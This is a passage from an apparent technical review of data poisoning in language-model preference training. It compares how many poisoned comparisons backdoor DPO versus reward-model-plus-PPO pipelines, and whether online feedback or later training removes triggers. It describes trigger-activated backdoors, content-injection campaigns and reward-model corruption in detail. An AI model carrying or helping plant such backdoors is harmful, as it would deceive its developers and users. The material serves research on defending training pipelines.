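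Each attack changed only a short answer to one question, and the models stayed accurate on the opposite case, such as lights that really were green. The results therefore don't show that 2% would be enough to make such a model harmful in general. Again, larger models were not consistently easier or harder to mislead. At the same poisoning rate, the attack about cars succeeded 86% of the time on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, more often than on the smaller version, but the smaller version was easier to mislead about traffic lights.

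### Does the count or the share matter?

All these attacks are described by their poisoning rate, but the same rate means more poisoned pairs in a larger dataset. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' data, 5% was about 2,100 pairs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) poisoned about 5% of a newer open preference dataset, or 13,680 pairs, to train Llama-3.1-8B. Larger datasets make an attacker's job harder if success depends on the share of pairs poisoned, but not if it depends on the number.

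The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

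Researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

In this experiment, however, Souly and colleagues always included as many honest refusals as poisoned examples, so half of the examples with harmful requests were poisoned, whatever the size of the dataset. They lowered the poisoned share of the whole dataset by adding examples that had little to do with refusing. A hundred poisoned examples might fail against 10,000 honest refusals. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason not to expect the number of poisoned examples needed to be constant, since it found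 that a model's sensitivity to poisoning in pretraining changed with the model's size and as training progressed.

Preference training may also need more poisoned examples than imitation does. When Fu and colleagues moved content injection from DPO to the supervised stage before it, the average increase in mentions rose from 4 to 86 percentage points for Phi-2, and from 43 to 95 for Llama-3-8B. The count of 250 was measured on documents that a model learns to reproduce, so it may not apply to comparisons.

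For DPO, whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters more probably depends on the attack. Labels flipped without a trigger compete directly with honest labels on similar pairs, so their share among those pairs should matter, which is consistent with the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed. A trigger that never occurs in honest data faces no such competition, so the number of training steps that include it may matter more than the amount of other data.

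No experiment described here tests this on preference pairs. Souly and colleagues write that earlier studies, including *PoisonBench*, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. *PoisonBench* did vary it, but in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together. The same is true of Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments. The closest test is the user-rating attack, which stayed nearly as strong when ordinary ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1, but it used KTO and single ratings instead of pairs.

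Whether the number of poisoned pairs matters or their share of the dataset would make a large difference in practice. On Llama 2, random backdoor poisoning began to work somewhere between 425 and 1,701 pairs. The figures in *Anatomy of Post-Training* imply a dataset of about 270,000 comparisons, of which 1,701 pairs would be 0.6%. That many might still be enough if the number matters, but the attacker would need about 11,000 if the share matters.

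## Is DPO easier to poison than a reward model followed by reinforcement learning?

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared their DPO results with earlier work on PPO and concluded that DPO is much easier to poison. They write that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough for DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. Others have accepted this conclusion. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes DPO's greater vulnerability as established by earlier work. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, whose experiment differed from the DPO one in ways that affect these percentages.

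### Where the PPO figure comes from

Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the same harmlessness comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues later used. They added a trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped their labels. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred responses, including the poisoned ones, then trained reward models on the comparisons, and finally ran PPO for one epoch on the same prompts.

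These percentages, for the smaller model, measure how often the reward models gave the safer response in an unseen pair the higher score. The selected pairs are those with the largest reward difference under a clean reward model.

| Poisoning rate | No trigger in the test prompt (random pairs poisoned) | Trigger present, random pairs poisoned | Trigger present, selected pairs poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
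| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.0 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 26.9 |

With only 212 poisoned pairs, the reward model scored the harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger was present, and this did not show in its accuracy on ordinary prompts. But the reversal was incomplete. A reward model that ranked every pair the opposite way would score about 27%, and the poisoned model came close to that only at a poisoning rate of 4–5%.

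The policy needed more poison. Rando and Tramèr had the trained models answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared at 5% for both model sizes and grew stronger at 10%. At 3%, it appeared only when they ran PPO for a second epoch or restricted the poison to one topic, murder. With the poison restricted to murder, the backdoor hardly spread to other topics. The "at least 4%" that Pathmanathan and colleagues quote is slightly lower than the original result.

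### Selected pairs against random pairs

The 0.5% figure for DPO comes from poisoning selected pairs, whereas the 5% figure for PPO comes from poisoning random ones. Poisoning a random 0.5% of pairs had almost no effect on DPO either. The DPO models had also trained for five epochs. After two epochs, poisoning a random 4% of pairs gave Llama 2 a reward gap of 0.41 between ordinary and triggered prompts, and poisoning 5% gave a gap of 2.12. So with random pairs and two epochs of training, DPO needed about as much poison as PPO.

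Pathmanathan and colleagues could reply that the methods differ in how much an attacker gains by selecting pairs, because choosing pairs by reward difference had not helped Rando and Tramèr. They suspect that learning in two steps, first a reward model and then a policy, protects PPO against efficiently chosen poison, but they did not test this.

The table above gives some reason to doubt it. At 0.5% and 1%, selection failed to help against the reward model, before any reinforcement learning. Training a reward model is supervised learning on pairs, just like DPO, so reinforcement learning can't explain those results. At 3%, selection did help, by nine points, although Rando and Tramèr describe the two strategies as very close.

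The choice of measure may also matter. Accuracy gives equal weight to close and clear comparisons, so poisoning the clearest pairs might change few rankings and still make the answers a model generates much more harmful. Neither group used the same measure to compare a DPO model and a reward model after poisoning the same selected pairs.

### Why the second stage might weaken an attack

In theory the two pipelines have the same optimal policy, so any difference must come from the training process. PPO can reward only responses that the policy generates. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts after imitation training. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 212 of the PPO prompts contain the trigger, so with one response per prompt, about two harmful answers are rewarded per epoch. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the number is about 21. In DPO the harmful answers are already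 in the dataset, and each training step on a poisoned pair changes their probability relative to the safe ones.

Rando and Tramèr give a similar account. More poison makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preference and gives the policy more triggered prompts from which to learn that harmful answers earn a high reward. The second effect depends on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts for PPO. With a separate set of prompts, the trigger might never appear during PPO.

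They also suggest that RLHF tolerates poison because it already tolerates ordinary disagreement between annotators. That may be true, but DPO trains on the same noisy labels, so this doesn't explain why PPO would be safer.

Reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor stronger. When Rando and Tramèr trained models only by imitation on data with 5% or 10% poison, the backdoor didn't generalize to new prompts and topics, but after PPO it did. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers used imitation training to plant the behavior of calling an "oracle" and then ran reinforcement learning on clean data. Qwen3-8B made no such calls during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, then began to, and by step 300 made them almost every time. At a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the same 600 steps of training didn't amplify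 the behavior. That attack didn't involve preference data, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may suppress a weak backdoor and amplify a slightly stronger one.

### Injected pairs that reached the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned language models through their reward models, at rates as low as 1%. The attack aims to make a model mention a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative light without a trigger. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 training pairs of SHP (1%) and 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). At least half of the new pairs ranked a response with the wanted mention above one that honest annotators had rejected. The rest taught the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the wrong sentiment.

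In 80–95% of tests, averaged over the targets, the poisoned reward models scored a response with the wanted mention higher than the one honest annotators had preferred. Clean reward models did so in 14–67% of tests. Poisoning didn't reduce the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N instead of PPO. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the policy, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, and trained it on the response the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of responses. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Ten of the twelve positive campaigns ended with the mention in at least 95% of responses, but negative campaigns were harder, and five never exceeded 3%.

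These results don't show that 1% would have been enough for Rando and Tramèr's attack. Few honest comparisons contradicted the injected pairs, since few annotators would have expressed a view on whether an answer should praise Coca-Cola. More importantly, Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the responses they wanted to the data for imitation training, where these made up 5.1% of the SHP examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF ones. The policy therefore already produced some of the mentions that the reward model would favour when reinforcement learning began.

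The attack succeeded whenever the policy mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its responses before Best-of-N began. At that rate, at least one of 32 responses has roughly an 82% chance of mentioning the target. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 3%, so even a thoroughly corrupted reward model would rarely have such a response to select. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that a clean model already mentions fairly often. They expect PPO to be vulnerable too but did not run it.

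### A theorem in DPO's favour

Nika and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Pathmanathan and colleagues. Their theorem compares the smallest number of injected pairs that produces a target policy under each method:

n_DPO ≥ κ · n_RLHF, where κ = (λD² / 0.278 − n) / ( (λW² + 2nW) / 0.278 )

As before, n is the number of honest comparisons, D is the target's distance from the reference policy, and λ is the strength of the added penalty. W is the length of the reward parameters that lead RLHF to the target. The formula leaves out the attacker's tolerance. Its numerator is the lower bound for DPO from the theory section, and its denominator is a number of false comparisons that is always enough to poison RLHF. If κ is 3, an attacker needs at least three times as many false comparisons against DPO as against RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative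 to RLHF, as the target moves away from the reference policy.

The theorem favours DPO only when κ is above 1. When κ is between 0 and 1, the theorem doesn't establish which method is harder to poison, and when κ is below 0, it is uninformative. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, then W = βD. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and D = 10, the ratio falls quickly as honest data accumulates.

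| Honest comparisons | κ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | DPO needs at least 100 times as many |
| 10 | 4.6 | DPO needs at least 4.6 times as many |
| 100 | 0.36 | Either method could be harder to poison |
| 1,000 | negative | Nothing |

About 43 honest comparisons are enough to bring κ down to 1. For a dataset as large as Pathmanathan and colleagues', κ exceeds 1 only if the target is about 8,600 away from the reference policy. At that distance, the log-odds between two responses can change by up to 17,200.

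Even the ratio of 100 in the first row has little to do with DPO as developers use it, because it comes from the penalties that Nika and colleagues add to the two losses. If w = β(θ − θ_ref), the DPO margin on a pair is w · v, which is also the margin of a linear reward model with parameters w, so the two methods minimise the same loss apart from the penalty. The penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖² for the reward model and (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for DPO, which equals (λ/2)‖w‖² / β². At β = 0.1 the DPO penalty is 100 times as strong. Without the penalties, and with the second stage solved exactly, both methods would learn the same policy from the same poisoned file.

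### Error rates under corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, build on the same equivalence. They show that under linear assumptions both methods come down to estimating the parameters of one logistic regression. Their attacker inspects the dataset and changes up to a fraction α of the labels. They then bound how much less true reward the learned policy earns than a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and regularisation terms, the bounds are

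RLHF: √(d · C_one) · ( √α + √(d/n) )

DPO: B · √C_all · ( √α + √(d/n) )

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons and B a limit on the size of the policy's parameters. More data shrinks the second term in the brackets, but it doesn't shrink √α. With 1% of the labels corrupted, √α is 0.1, and halving it requires cutting the corruption to 0.25%. If the data varies enough in every direction of the feature space, the RLHF bound improves and its corruption term grows in proportion to α instead.

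Corruption therefore enters both bounds in the same way. Since B typically grows like √d, the main difference is in the C terms, which measure coverage and are larger when it is poor. C_one depends only on how well the dataset covers the comparison policy, while C_all depends on how well it covers every policy that DPO could have learned, and is often much larger. This favors RLHF, but only an unusual version that considers all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well and judges each policy by the least favorable of them, a principle called pessimism. Ordinary PPO uses a single fitted reward model and doesn't have this guarantee. Both results are upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that DPO does worse.

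Zhou, Wu and Orabona also cover developers who randomise some labels to protect annotators' privacy. If an attacker acts after the randomisation, the corruption term grows by a factor of about 2.2 at a common privacy setting (ε = 1). The factor is the same for both methods.

The bounds don't settle the argument about backdoors because they describe reward averaged over prompts. A backdoor hardly affects that average if ordinary users never type the trigger.

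### The same data and models

The study closest to a direct test is by Sanderson and colleagues, who attacked both pipelines with randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons. They used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, trained each stage for one epoch, and measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

DPO was much easier to poison. With clean imitation data, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons made Qwen3-1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. Training with a reward model and reinforcement learning left the same model unharmed, even with poison in 10% of the comparisons and 2% of the refusal examples used in imitation training.

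An experiment on Llama-3 8B, with a separate trigger for each stage, found a similar difference. With 1% of the DPO data poisoned, a clean reward model scored answers to triggered prompts at −5.23 on average, and answers to prompts without the trigger at 1.14. With 3% of the reward model's data poisoned, that stage's trigger had almost no effect.

The two pipelines were not fully matched, however. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights in DPO but used LoRA for PPO, with a higher learning rate to compensate. They also set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. For a reward difference of 1, the optimal policy's odds change by a factor of 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by a factor of 28 when it is 0.3. The stronger penalty could explain part of PPO's apparent resistance to poisoning, and a run with equal β values would show how much.

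PPO's resistance also depended on the imitation data. In the larger models, poisoning only the reward model at a 5% rate had almost no effect, but adding poison to the imitation stage made the attack work. For Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22, was enough. PPO or DPO on clean data suppressed a backdoor planted only in the imitation stage.

This may explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack, which poisoned both stages, worked at 5%. They state that it also works with clean imitation data, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result. Poisoning both stages is realistic because developers often use the preferred responses from a comparison dataset as imitation data, so a single corrupted file can poison both. Running PPO after DPO isn't a reliable remedy. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO, and it survived later PPO with a poisoned reward model.

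### How much easier?

DPO results differ from one another by more than the supposed gap between DPO and PPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models criticise AI when a prompt touched on the subject. After one epoch of DPO with LoRA, a Pythia model did this in 30% of its responses and a Qwen model in 7%. Yet both models had learned to give the poisoned response a higher probability than the alternative in almost every pair. The share of pairs in which they did so rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

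A DPO model can also rank the attacker's preferred responses above others without writing them, much as a reward model can be corrupted while the policy stays safe. The two 0.5% figures therefore aren't directly comparable, because one measures a reward model's rankings and the other a DPO model's answers.

DPO is probably easier to backdoor than a reward model followed by PPO when the attacker controls only the comparisons and the imitation data is clean. The evidence comes mainly from Sanderson and colleagues, and it doesn't establish a fixed ratio such as 0.5% to 4%. The difference may arise because PPO can reinforce the bad behaviour only after the model happens to produce it. That explanation seems more likely than the loss function, since the two methods are equivalent in the linear theory.

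## Does fresh feedback protect online RLHF?

In online RLHF, people or programs label the current model's responses during training. Honest labels can correct what the model learned from false comparisons, but only on the prompts someone submits and for the faults labelers penalize.

### What a new label can correct

Suppose poisoned data has taught a model to recommend a knife for removing limescale from a kettle. Training on a fixed dataset wouldn't reveal this, because the model doesn't generate any answers. In an online round, the model answers the kettle question twice. If one answer recommends the knife and the other citric acid, an honest annotator prefers the citric acid, and the new pair contradicts the false ones. DPO gives this correction a large weight because the model ranks the pair the other way, which is also why it gives a flipped label a large weight.

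New responses also extend the coverage of the comparison data. DPO can make responses more likely even if nobody compared them. If the model has begun telling people to boil the kettle dry, an annotator sees that advice for the first time when comparing its new answers.

A badly poisoned model is harder to correct in this way. If it recommends the knife in 95% of its answers, only 9.5% of pairs of independent answers contain one good answer and one bad one. In the other pairs, the annotator can't express a preference against the knife. A developer can instead compare the model's answer with one from another model, provided the other model doesn't share the fault.

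### Fifty poisoned pairs and five clean rounds

Suppose an attacker plants 50 backdoor pairs in a dataset of 10,000, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The developer then collects five rounds of 10,000 honest comparisons each and trains on everything together. The overall poisoning rate falls to 50 in 60,000, or 0.08%. But if none of the new prompts contains the trigger, the rate among triggered prompts is still 100%, and the model gets no honest feedback on how to respond to them.

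The outcome depends on how many of the 50,000 new prompts contain the trigger. The margins below come from the earlier local share formula, which assumes the model can distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

| New honest pairs with the trigger | Overall poisoning rate | Local share | Best-fitting margin for the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 100% | falls without limit |
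| 5 | 0.08% | 91% | −2.3 |
| 50 | 0.08% | 50% | 0 |
| 450 | 0.08% | 10% | 2.2 |

The last row requires the trigger to appear in 0.9% of new prompts. Ordinary users might type a common phrase that often, but an attacker who wants to avoid correction can choose a rare one. The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary users will then seldom set off the backdoor.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asks for a bird and gets an obsolete nineteenth-century bird name. When that user asked the fine-tuned model general questions, it answered like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for a bird and got a name still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for the named user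 and stayed low for everyone else.

They argue that the user's name and the task always occur together in the 600 examples, so training can attribute the old-fashioned answers to the task. The clean examples show the task without the name, so training attributes those answers to the name instead. In another experiment, they trained on the poisoned examples alone for just as long and got no backdoor, which ruled out the extra training steps as the cause. The effect was weaker when the clean examples were unrelated instructions instead of ones resembling the poisoned examples.

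Five clean rounds wouldn't necessarily strengthen a preference backdoor. Clarke and colleagues used imitation examples mixed into one dataset. A poisoned preference dataset usually contains thousands of similar honest pairs without the trigger from the start, so adding more may have little effect. But their results do show that a developer can't assume a lower poisoning rate means a weaker backdoor.

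### Fresh responses with an old judge

Many pipelines that developers call online use a reward model to label new responses. If the developer trained that model on the poisoned comparisons, sampling more responses does not alone correct its scores. It only moves the policy closer to the one that is optimal under those scores.

Suppose the reward model scores harmful answers higher on triggered prompts, and the developer reuses the original 10,000 prompts for five rounds. Each round can add another 50 false comparisons, so the file could end up with as many as 300 among 60,000, which would keep the poisoning rate at 0.5%.

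An early experiment supports this. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), corrupted rankings made the final policy produce longer answers, either in general or only when a trigger word appeared, even though the policy generated its own responses during reinforcement learning.

False labels in the old comparisons can't affect a judge that doesn't depend on them. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that checks each answer against a reference solution. With online DPO, the model solved 58.7% of a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 53.7% with offline DPO. Sanderson and colleagues make the same point about GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt, when it uses checkable rewards. However, most of what people want from a chat model has no reference solution.

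An independent judge protects the model only if it penalises the planted behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the reward measured correctness on clean data. The planted behaviour was to consult an outside source that returned correct answers, so accurate scoring rewarded it. Human labels could fail in a similar way, because an annotator with no view on cars might not object to the mentions of Tesla that *PoisonBench* added to otherwise good responses.

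### Why a fixed dataset is harder to learn from

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for rewards instead of comparisons. Their learner receives N records, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. An attacker inspects the records and replaces a fraction ε of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose reward falls short of the best by less than the order of

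d · H · ε

where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce this error.

The factor d comes from concentrating the attack. In the simplest case, every combination of situation and action has its own feature, so at least one of the d combinations makes up no more than 1/d of the data. The attacker corrupts only records of that combination. With 100 combinations and ε = 0.5%, the attacker can replace half the records of the rarest one, so a low poisoning rate becomes a high local share. The proof works even if the attacker changes only rewards and never looks at the individual records.

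Their second result concerns a learner who doesn't know ε. Imagine choosing between two actions from 10,000 records. Only 50 records involve the first action, and all of them show a reward of 1. The other 9,950 involve the second action and show an average reward of 0.5. Two histories fit these records equally well:

- Nobody tampered with them, and the first action always earns 1.
- The first action always earns 0, and an attacker changed all 50 rewards.

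A learner that does well on clean data must choose the first action, which loses 0.5 every time in the second history. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that when the data covers some actions poorly, no algorithm can both approach the best policy on clean data and stay reliable when a fraction ε might be corrupt, unless it is told which case applies.

Knowing ε helps because it lets the learner be cautious. If up to 0.5% of the records may be false, all 50 might be, so the learner chooses the second action. This is a serious mistake in the first history, but a cautious learner is only guaranteed to match policies that the data covers well. If the data covers every action well, the learner doesn't need to know ε.

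An online learner can try both actions. If it splits 10,000 new trials evenly, the first action gets 5,000 records. An attacker who can again change only 50 records can raise that action's average reward from 0 to 0.01, so the learner's estimate stays close to the true value. The attacker's budget is still 0.5% of the records, but neither action now has so few records that the attacker can change them all.

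Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits to the online advantage. The algorithm they cite for unknown ε needs an exploration policy that already visits the relevant situations. Without one, the best online method they knew of tolerated a corrupted fraction of only about 1/√T over T episodes, or 0.1% for a million episodes. They also didn't prove that online learning avoids the factor d. The best lower bound for online learning was Hε, but nobody knew whether any algorithm could match it without extra help.

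### From rewards to comparisons

The example with two actions also applies to comparisons, because a reward of 0 or 1 holds as much information as a label. Suppose responses that praise a certain brand appear in 50 of 10,000 comparisons and always win. Either annotators like the praise or an attacker supplied all 50 labels, and a DPO model may start praising the brand in either case. If it does, online annotators will compare its praise with ordinary answers thousands of times, and 50 false labels will be too few to obscure their preferences.

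A backdoor is different because the model generates its responses but not its prompts. The learner in the example could try the neglected action at any time, but a language model can't make users type a trigger. Sampling from the current policy therefore extends coverage to new responses but not to new prompts. The loss in these theorems is also an average over situations, so a policy with a rarely used backdoor counts as nearly optimal.

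Mandal and colleagues extended the offline theory to corrupted comparisons. For online learning, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) analyses a learner that repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins, while an attacker corrupts the outcomes by a total of at most C. The paper proves an upper limit on the learner's cumulative loss, but the limit grows with the number of options, so it is uninformative for a language model that could write an astronomical number of responses.

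### One method in both settings

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, analyse a single method, DPO-COV, offline and online. They add a noise term ξ to the Bradley–Terry model for each label:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + ξ )

An honest label has ξ = 0. During training, the method estimates ξ for every pair and adds a penalty of λ|ξ| to the loss, so it attributes a label to noise only when the label fits badly. At the best ξ, a pair's weight in the gradient is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ, where the margin m now includes a small adjustment for response length. At λ = 0.7, a flipped label on a pair with a margin of 4 gets a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.98. The cap does little against a backdoor, since there are no honest pairs with triggered prompts to counteract the poisoned ones.

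The offline version also raises the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset, to keep the policy close to what the data covers. On a flipped pair, this favours the response wrongly labelled as preferred. The online version gathers one comparison at a time, between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then retrains on everything collected so far. Its extra term has the opposite sign and encourages the policy to try responses that the reference policy wouldn't write.

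Both analyses assume that true rewards lie between 0 and R and that the learner's set of possible reward functions contains the true one. With S for the sum of all |ξ|, M for the effective number of reward functions in the set and δ for the chance that the guarantee fails, the errors are at most

offline: (G_off² + 1) · (3 + e^R) · √( (S + 5 log(M/δ)) / N )

online: 37 · (3 + e^R) · log T · √( G_on · (S + log(4TM/δ)) / T )

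where N and T are the numbers of comparisons. Corruption enters both through the same ratio, S divided by the number of comparisons. If a constant share of labels is corrupt, S grows with the dataset and neither error goes to zero. If S grows no faster than log N or log T, both errors shrink at roughly the rate for clean data.

The main difference is coverage. G_off measures how well the stored comparisons cover the best policy's responses, and if G_off is infinite, the offline guarantee fails. G_on doesn't depend on a stored dataset. It is small if a single policy could give reasonable probability to every response that any policy in the class might produce. It can be very large for a broad class. For example, if the class contains k policies that each always give a different response, G_on is at least k.

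Suppose honest annotators would prefer a response 5% of the time. An attacker who makes it win 99% of the time adds noise of about 7.5, so 50 such pairs give S ≈ 377. The square root of S/N falls from 0.19 with 10,000 comparisons to 0.08 after five clean rounds. But with R = 3 and both coverage coefficients at 1, the bounds multiply this square root by 46 offline and about 9,400 online. Rewards can differ by at most 3, so neither bound is informative at this size. The online bound is also much looser, so the theorems don't establish that online training is safer.

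They also provide little information about the noise estimates, because both require λ to be at least σ(R), which is 0.95 for R = 3. When rewards stay between 0 and R, no pair's weight can exceed σ(R), so the cap never applies and every estimated ξ is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that the rest of the method tolerates a limited amount of noise.

Their experiment on 7,000 stored comparisons used λ = 0.7, where the cap does apply. The DPO-COV model beat a version of GPT-4 in 7.6% of comparisons, ordinary DPO in 6.3%, and a variant with only the noise terms in 7.0%. They used the dataset as published, so the experiment tests tolerance of ordinary errors, not of an attack.

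### Attacking the feedback as it arrives

Ongoing feedback also gives attackers ongoing access, as with the user ratings described earlier. An attacker who labels in later rounds can read the current model's responses and save false labels for the ones that matter to the attack, whereas someone poisoning a fixed dataset has to guess which pairs the future model will distinguish most clearly.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, analyze such an attack theoretically. Their learner estimates the reward of a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, by asking people m times to compare it with a fixed reference trajectory and averaging the answers. The attacker can change these labels before the learner receives them, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. The attacker passes on the honest labels for any trajectory that the target policy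 could produce. For any other trajectory, the attacker replaces them with labels drawn as if its reward were zero. This makes the target policy look best, and the researchers prove that the learner ends up with a policy close to it.

They count the cost as the number of labels changed, and bound it by roughly

d_R² / (ε²α²)

Here d_R measures the complexity of the set of reward functions, ε is the learner's target accuracy and α is the smallest slope of σ over the relevant rewards. They describe the number of attacked trajectories as small, and in their simulation it did grow more slowly than the total number. One reason is that the learner increasingly follows the target policy, whose labels need no changes. But the number of human comparisons the learner needs grows in much the same way as this bound, so the theorem allows the attacker to change a large share of the labels that people actually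 give.

The learner is also easier to mislead than a developer who keeps checking. Once it has estimated a trajectory's reward, it stores the estimate and never queries that trajectory again, so it gets no later honest label that could correct the estimate.

The proposed defence assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m labels for any one trajectory, and that the learner knows C. It raises every average, low ones the most, to offset labels that an attacker may have pushed down. It also collects more labels when C is larger. Yang and colleagues note that no algorithm can work if C has no limit. Zhang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, suggested that online learners could do without knowing a limit on the corruption.

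The simulation used an 11-by-11 grid where moving right earned the most reward and the attacker wanted the learner to move down. The attack succeeded without the defence, but with the defence the learner took the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as with no attack. However, the stated settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each position and action, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, fewer than one in a million. The simulation, which involved no language model, therefore showed the defence working only against a very weak attacker and with far more labels than people could supply.

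### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Experiments on language models are more encouraging than the dilution example, at least for backdoors planted by imitation. Sanderson and colleagues made models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples. DPO or PPO on clean preference data then reduced compliance to nearly zero, even though the clean data didn't contain the trigger.

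The two-parameter model from earlier suggests why. The margin in favour of the safe response is a on ordinary prompts and a + b on triggered ones. If a is 2.2 and b is −5, the triggered margin is −2.8. Later training on honest, untriggered pairs raises a, which also raises the triggered margin. At a = 5.2, that margin is 0.2, so the model prefers the safe response even with the trigger. In the dilution example, the poisoned pairs stayed in the dataset and kept lowering b. A developer who trains on new data alone therefore has a better chance of removing the backdoor than one who, like Bai and colleagues, mixes old and new data.

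This depends on the model treating a triggered prompt much like the same prompt without the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which one round of safety training made backdoors with short triggers nearly useless, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. With a short trigger, the harmful request still dominated the model's internal activity, so safety training on ordinary harmful requests also overwrote the backdoor.

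Souly and colleagues also found that clean examples could weaken a backdoor. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, then trained the models on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 or more of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers caution that they had planted the GPT-3.5 backdoor by fine-tuning, which probably changed only a small part of the model. The clean examples also targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer can't do without knowing what that behaviour is.

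Backdoors planted in pretraining, before any of these stages, can last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks one through the rest of training. In a model with 4 billion parameters, its average success rate was 16.2% after imitation training, 16.4% after DPO and 12.5% after GRPO. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the rates were 8.7%, 8.7% and 4.8%. DPO barely changed the averages, and GRPO, which trains on the model's own responses, lowered them by only 3.9 percentage points. Results varied widely between runs, from 1.9% to 22.4% for the larger model after GRPO.

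Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training only deactivates an imitation backdoor, but one of their own experiments looks more like removal. When they put clean DPO after the poisoned imitation stage on Llama-3 8B, PPO with a poisoned reward model failed to bring the backdoor back. They base their argument on runs in which poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning either one alone, but those runs had no clean stage between the poisoned imitation data and the poisoned preference data.

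The DPO backdoor in the same study survived PPO, but it is not a counterexample because PPO used a poisoned reward model that favored the behavior the attacker wanted. None of these experiments tests poisoned DPO followed by honest labels on the model's new responses, as would happen if a developer trained on a corrupted public dataset and then started collecting feedback.

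## What can a developer do with a dataset that may be poisoned?

A developer who can't collect new labels can search the dataset for false comparisons and delete them, or train on it with a method that limits the damage they do. Deletion works only if the false comparisons look different from honest ones in some way. Robust training methods rely on assumptions about how many labels are false and how they are distributed, and an attacker can try to violate those assumptions.

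### Filters borrowed from image classification

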